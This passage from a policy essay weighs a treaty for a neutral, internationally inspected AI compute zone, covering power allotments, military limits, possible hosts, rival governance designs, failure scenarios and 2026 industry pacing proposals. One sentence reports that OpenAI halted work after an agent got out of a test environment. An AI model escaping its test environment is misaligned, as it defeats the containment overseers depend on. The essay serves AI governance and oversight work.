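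Allotments would last four years and lapse if the tenant left most of the power unused for six months, so that no government could keep an allotment while its chips sat idle.

Reserved power is of little use without chips. At Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt, hardware for 100 megawatts costs $3 billion, or $750 million a year if it lasts four years. Even if the host took nothing, the zone's income after paying $30 million for resident inspectors would cover only about a quarter of that annual cost. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, argues that poorer countries can get most of the developmental value by adapting open models to their own languages, farming and health services, at a fraction of the cost of training from scratch. Adapting open models would be a better use of the reserved share than a frontier training run that its holders could not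 afford.

### Military limits when models can leave

Besides keeping soldiers out, the zone could ban training on military data, because software in the neutral data centre could check for it. But adapting a finished model for military use takes little computing, so an army could take a general model trained in the zone and adapt it at home. A post-training run of 10²³ FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft agreement would ban such work, takes about three days on a thousand H100s.

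The zone could instead keep the weights inside and let customers use the models only over the internet, so that inspectors could cut off a user who broke the rules. Tenants would then need much of their power to run models for customers, and few governments would let their ministries depend on a service that could be cut off from another country. The draft lets models leave after inspection and applies Nkom's test for satellite data, under which an army may be one customer among many but may not be the only customer or the main reason for the work.

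Demilitarisation in this sense would protect the site more than it would restrain armies. Stauffacher reports that in June 2026 attackers struck data centres in the Gulf, claiming that the centres supported the other side's military operations, and that the outages spread to banks, transport and logistics in neighbouring countries that were not in the war. If a host could show that no army was using its data centres, an attacker would at least lose that justification.

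Through inspection, every party would also learn what a new model could do before it left the zone, so no party's military could surprise the others with it. Advance notice is a weaker protection than the words "never be used for warlike purposes" suggest, but inspectors could actually provide it.

### Who could host it

Few countries have spare power and are acceptable to both Washington and Beijing. A one-gigawatt zone running all year would use 8.76 million megawatt-hours, not counting cooling, which is more than two-fifths of what Iceland generates. Iceland also belongs to NATO. Switzerland is neutral and has long experience with international bodies, but it has little spare land or electricity. Countries like these would be better hosts for the neutral data centre.

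Mongolia, which Kokotajlo has suggested for American data centres, would have to roughly double its electricity supply. It also lies between Russia and China, so every cable and railway out of the country crosses one or the other. To be a credible host, it would need foreign-built power stations and transit guarantees from both neighbours, either of which could break its guarantee at any time.

The Gulf states have money, and the Emirates could have chips running within 22 months of approving a project. After the attacks of 2026, they would also have to offer air defences and a convincing ban on military computing. Canada has power and stable courts, but it is a close American ally, so it would have to offer Beijing much more, probably including Chinese inspectors based permanently in Canada.

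Brazil looks like the best candidate on paper. The zone would use little more than 1 per cent of the country's electricity, and Brazil belongs to neither rival's alliance. Brazil and Argentina have also inspected each other's nuclear sites through a joint agency since 1991, so foreign inspectors would not be new there. But Brazil might not want the role. Tenants that could build elsewhere would pay it little, so most of its reward would have to come from other governments, perhaps as trade concessions or a share of the reserved power.

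### Three rival designs

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's 2025 blueprint proposes that middle powers train frontier models together. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff, and their access and licences could depend on what they put in, as at CERN, the European physics laboratory. Training jointly avoids the argument over allotment, since everyone works on the same models. The project would be expensive. The blueprint projects that by 2028 the leading cluster will cost about $21 billion and a single leading training run $6.6 billion, though it warns that such figures are unreliable.

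The partnership would give its members access but would do nothing to reassure the United States and China about each other. Its expected benefits include strengthening members' military capabilities, which a compute zone is supposed to avoid doing. It would also try to rely as little as possible on compute in non-member countries, so it probably would not want to be a tenant unless its members also ran the zone.

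An agency modelled on the IAEA would leave data centres where they are. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes how one could grow out of the national institutes that already test AI models. The institutes would evaluate frontier models together, agree on safeguards at summits, begin monitoring whether states apply them, and only then trial inspections of data centres. Such an agency could reach every member's sites, whereas a zone's inspectors see only those in the zone. Belfield admits that building these institutions may take years or decades. A zone could speed up the last stage by giving inspectors somewhere to practise, but Belfield's plan does not depend on one.

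Stauffacher, writing for ICT4Peace, wants binding rules only for loss of control over the most advanced systems and for biological, cyber or military misuse. The proposal follows the banking reforms after 2008, when governments agreed on shared standards for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system and left other banks to national regulators. Governments identified the banks that needed shared standards partly by size and partly by judgement. The AI rules would similarly cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP that also have abilities well beyond the previous state of the art. A UN scientific panel would review the threshold at fixed intervals. The same duties would apply to American and Chinese models wherever developers trained them.

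This is a better way to decide what to forbid than a zone is, because it applies everywhere, but the paper gives little detail on how anyone would check compliance. It takes the access problem more seriously than most. Stauffacher thinks no binding treaty will attract broad support if it seems to keep the technology from countries that don't already have it, and that many poorer states feel cheated by the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise to share peaceful nuclear technology. The reserved tenth of a compute zone would face the same suspicion if it came without chips.

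### The host seizes the site

A newly elected government that campaigned against the zone sends police to occupy the data halls. The treaty forbids this, but the arbitrators would take months to rule against the host state, which would control hardware worth $30 billion in the meantime.

The hardware would lose value quickly without replacement chips and foreign engineers. Losing the model weights would be worse, since a copy takes minutes to make and keeps its value longer than a broken cluster. Encrypting everything that leaves the perimeter would not protect the weights from police who were already inside.

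The draft would need to let each tenant wipe its own machines remotely, but a tenant could use this power to destroy evidence before an inspection. The remedy is to keep the encrypted records in another country, as Estonia does with its state registers. A tenant that erased its cluster would then still have to account for what the cluster had been doing. This is a good reason to put the neutral data centre outside the host's territory, even though a nearby site would be more convenient.

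A great power could also take the site by force, as Spain took Tangier in 1940, and no treaty clause would stop it. Wiping the machines would at least leave the invader with only the chips.

### A major power stays out

If the United States stayed out, the zone would probably never open. American export controls apply to the best chips wherever a buyer wants to install them, and Washington could refuse the licences. China has no comparable control over the zone's supplies.

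If China stayed out, the zone could still open and poorer states could still use their reserved share, but the ceiling on training would bind only companies that China already regards as rivals. American developers would ask why they should accept the ceiling, and they could avoid it by building in Texas.

The draft could deal with this by starting inspection and the reserved share when the zone opened, but applying the ceiling only once both the United States and China had joined. A board seat would be reserved for China, so it would not have to bargain for one. The Soviet Union wanted diplomatic recognition when it accepted Norwegian sovereignty, and chips are the only thing of comparable value that the zone can offer China. If Chinese developers could keep renting chips in Indonesia or Japan, China might put off joining indefinitely.

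### A party puts a zone-trained model to military use

A French company trains a model in the zone, passes inspection and sells the model worldwide. A year later, journalists report that the French defence ministry has adapted it to choose targets.

The zone's meters would not have detected this. France has not clearly broken the treaty either, because its ministry bought what any other customer could buy. The case would be different if the company had trained a special version in the zone for the ministry alone. Inspectors might identify that version from its training data, and the board could then take away the company's allotment. But if the ministry adapted the model at home, which would be the sensible choice, the other parties could only complain.

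A stricter clause could forbid any military use of zone-trained models, anywhere and for ever. Governments would sign it only if they did not expect to need the models, and nobody could verify it. It might also do harm, because each unproved accusation would weaken confidence in the clauses that inspectors can check, such as the computing limits. Norway's refusal to let American and Turkish satellites use Svalbard worked because Norway controlled the antenna. A zone loses that kind of control when the model leaves, so its treaty should not claim to have it.

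### A new training method makes the limits obsolete

This may already be happening. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he credits better algorithms with much of the recent progress and expects more as AI takes over some of the research. Most of that year's Claude models would fall below Stauffacher's threshold, however capable they were.

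McCandlish said that since June Anthropic has recommended that regulators lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP. The draft uses that figure to decide which models inspectors examine, and the board could lower it further with six votes. The board should also be able to order an inspection of any model with surprising abilities, however little compute was used to train it. Stauffacher requires both high compute and high capability, but after Anthropic's disclosure, requiring either one would be safer.

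None of this helps with training outside the zone. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need nine and a half months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP but only 29 days to reach 10²⁵. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, calls McCandlish's disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Under Plan A, for example, publishing better algorithms was supposed to be safe because inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. A commenter points out that McCandlish spoke of most models, so Anthropic's strongest ones may have used more compute.

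That correction is fair, but it only delays the problem. Belfield wrote in 2024 that the case for all four of his institutions would be much weaker if algorithms or distributed training improved significantly. The case for a compute zone would weaken even more, because an agency can widen its search to smaller clusters, while a zone's boundaries are fixed.

### An inspector is accused of spying

An American tenant says it caught a Chinese inspector photographing the cabling between two pods. Beijing says the tenant made this up. The accusation would be plausible even if it were false. Iraq accused UN weapons inspectors of spying in the 1990s, and American officials acknowledged in 1999 that US spies had worked under cover on the inspection teams.

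If an accusation could stop inspection, a tenant with something to hide would make one. The draft would therefore let the tenant bar the accused inspector at once, but the tenant could not run anything above the inspection threshold until a replacement arrived. China could send one within three days. For a 400-megawatt tenant with $12 billion of hardware, three idle days would cost about $25 million in depreciation, which should deter frivolous accusations but not serious ones. Inspectors from states with no stake in the dispute would examine the photographs and report to the arbitrators within 14 days.

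China could also abuse the rule by provoking repeated incidents to keep a competitor's chips idle. If a second complaint against it is upheld within a year, China should lose the right to choose its own inspectors for that tenant, and neutral staff should replace them.

The best way to protect companies' secrets is to show inspectors little worth stealing. If the neutral data centre releases only test results, an inspector on the floor needs to see seals, serial numbers and cables, but no code. Cable layouts are still commercially sensitive, and an experienced engineer could learn something from them. Companies would have to accept that risk, and some would refuse.

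### The politics of late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies proposed ways to slow themselves down. Their plans place duties on companies, which a legislature can do without a territorial zone, and none of the plans appears to call for one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggests an American law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of frontier development. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

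A zone could enforce such a wait physically, because inspectors hold one of the two keys needed to take a model out. But that rule would be harsher than Amodei's, which delays a model's use in research but not its sale. Amodei also wants Washington to coordinate with Beijing on safety while "holding the line on export controls". The draft zone would make the best American chips available to Chinese tenants, so he would probably oppose it unless those tenants were controlled much more tightly than Chinese customers of South-East Asian data centres are now.

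OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman on 30 November, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI suspended work on its strongest models in September, when an agent got out of a test environment, and that the company says the halt hurt it competitively. The proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that broke it.

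OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next fragments probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. A better model has a lower score. Perplexity's advantage over FLOP is that it reflects improvements in algorithms. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks it is a good candidate for tracking progress and quotes a METR employee who considers it much better than compute alone.

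In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures on 4 December and offered to work on shared measures, but he sees serious drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit. Perplexity describes a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on perplexity would leave reinforcement learning unrestricted and push companies to do more of it. Companies could also game the score.

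Inspectors at a neutral data centre could prevent one kind of gaming by choosing text that nobody had seen, running the model on it there and publishing only the score. They would have to calculate the score per character, because companies divide text into fragments differently. The score would not answer Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning, so the board would still need tests of the finished model. The draft treaty could use all three measures, and the board could change how much each one counted as it learned which ones companies were evading.

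Several of these proposals have no one to do the checking. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. A statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) called in September for a pacing framework that the companies would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify. Neither proposal requires a zone, but both would need a secure place to test models whose owners do not trust each other, which the draft treaty's inspectors have.

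Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 may offer a chance to discuss such a treaty. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and independent checks. The G20 includes the United States and China, as well as Brazil, Canada and Saudi Arabia. Such a large group is more likely to agree on principles than on inspectors, although a proposal for a jointly run test centre would be small enough to include in an annex.
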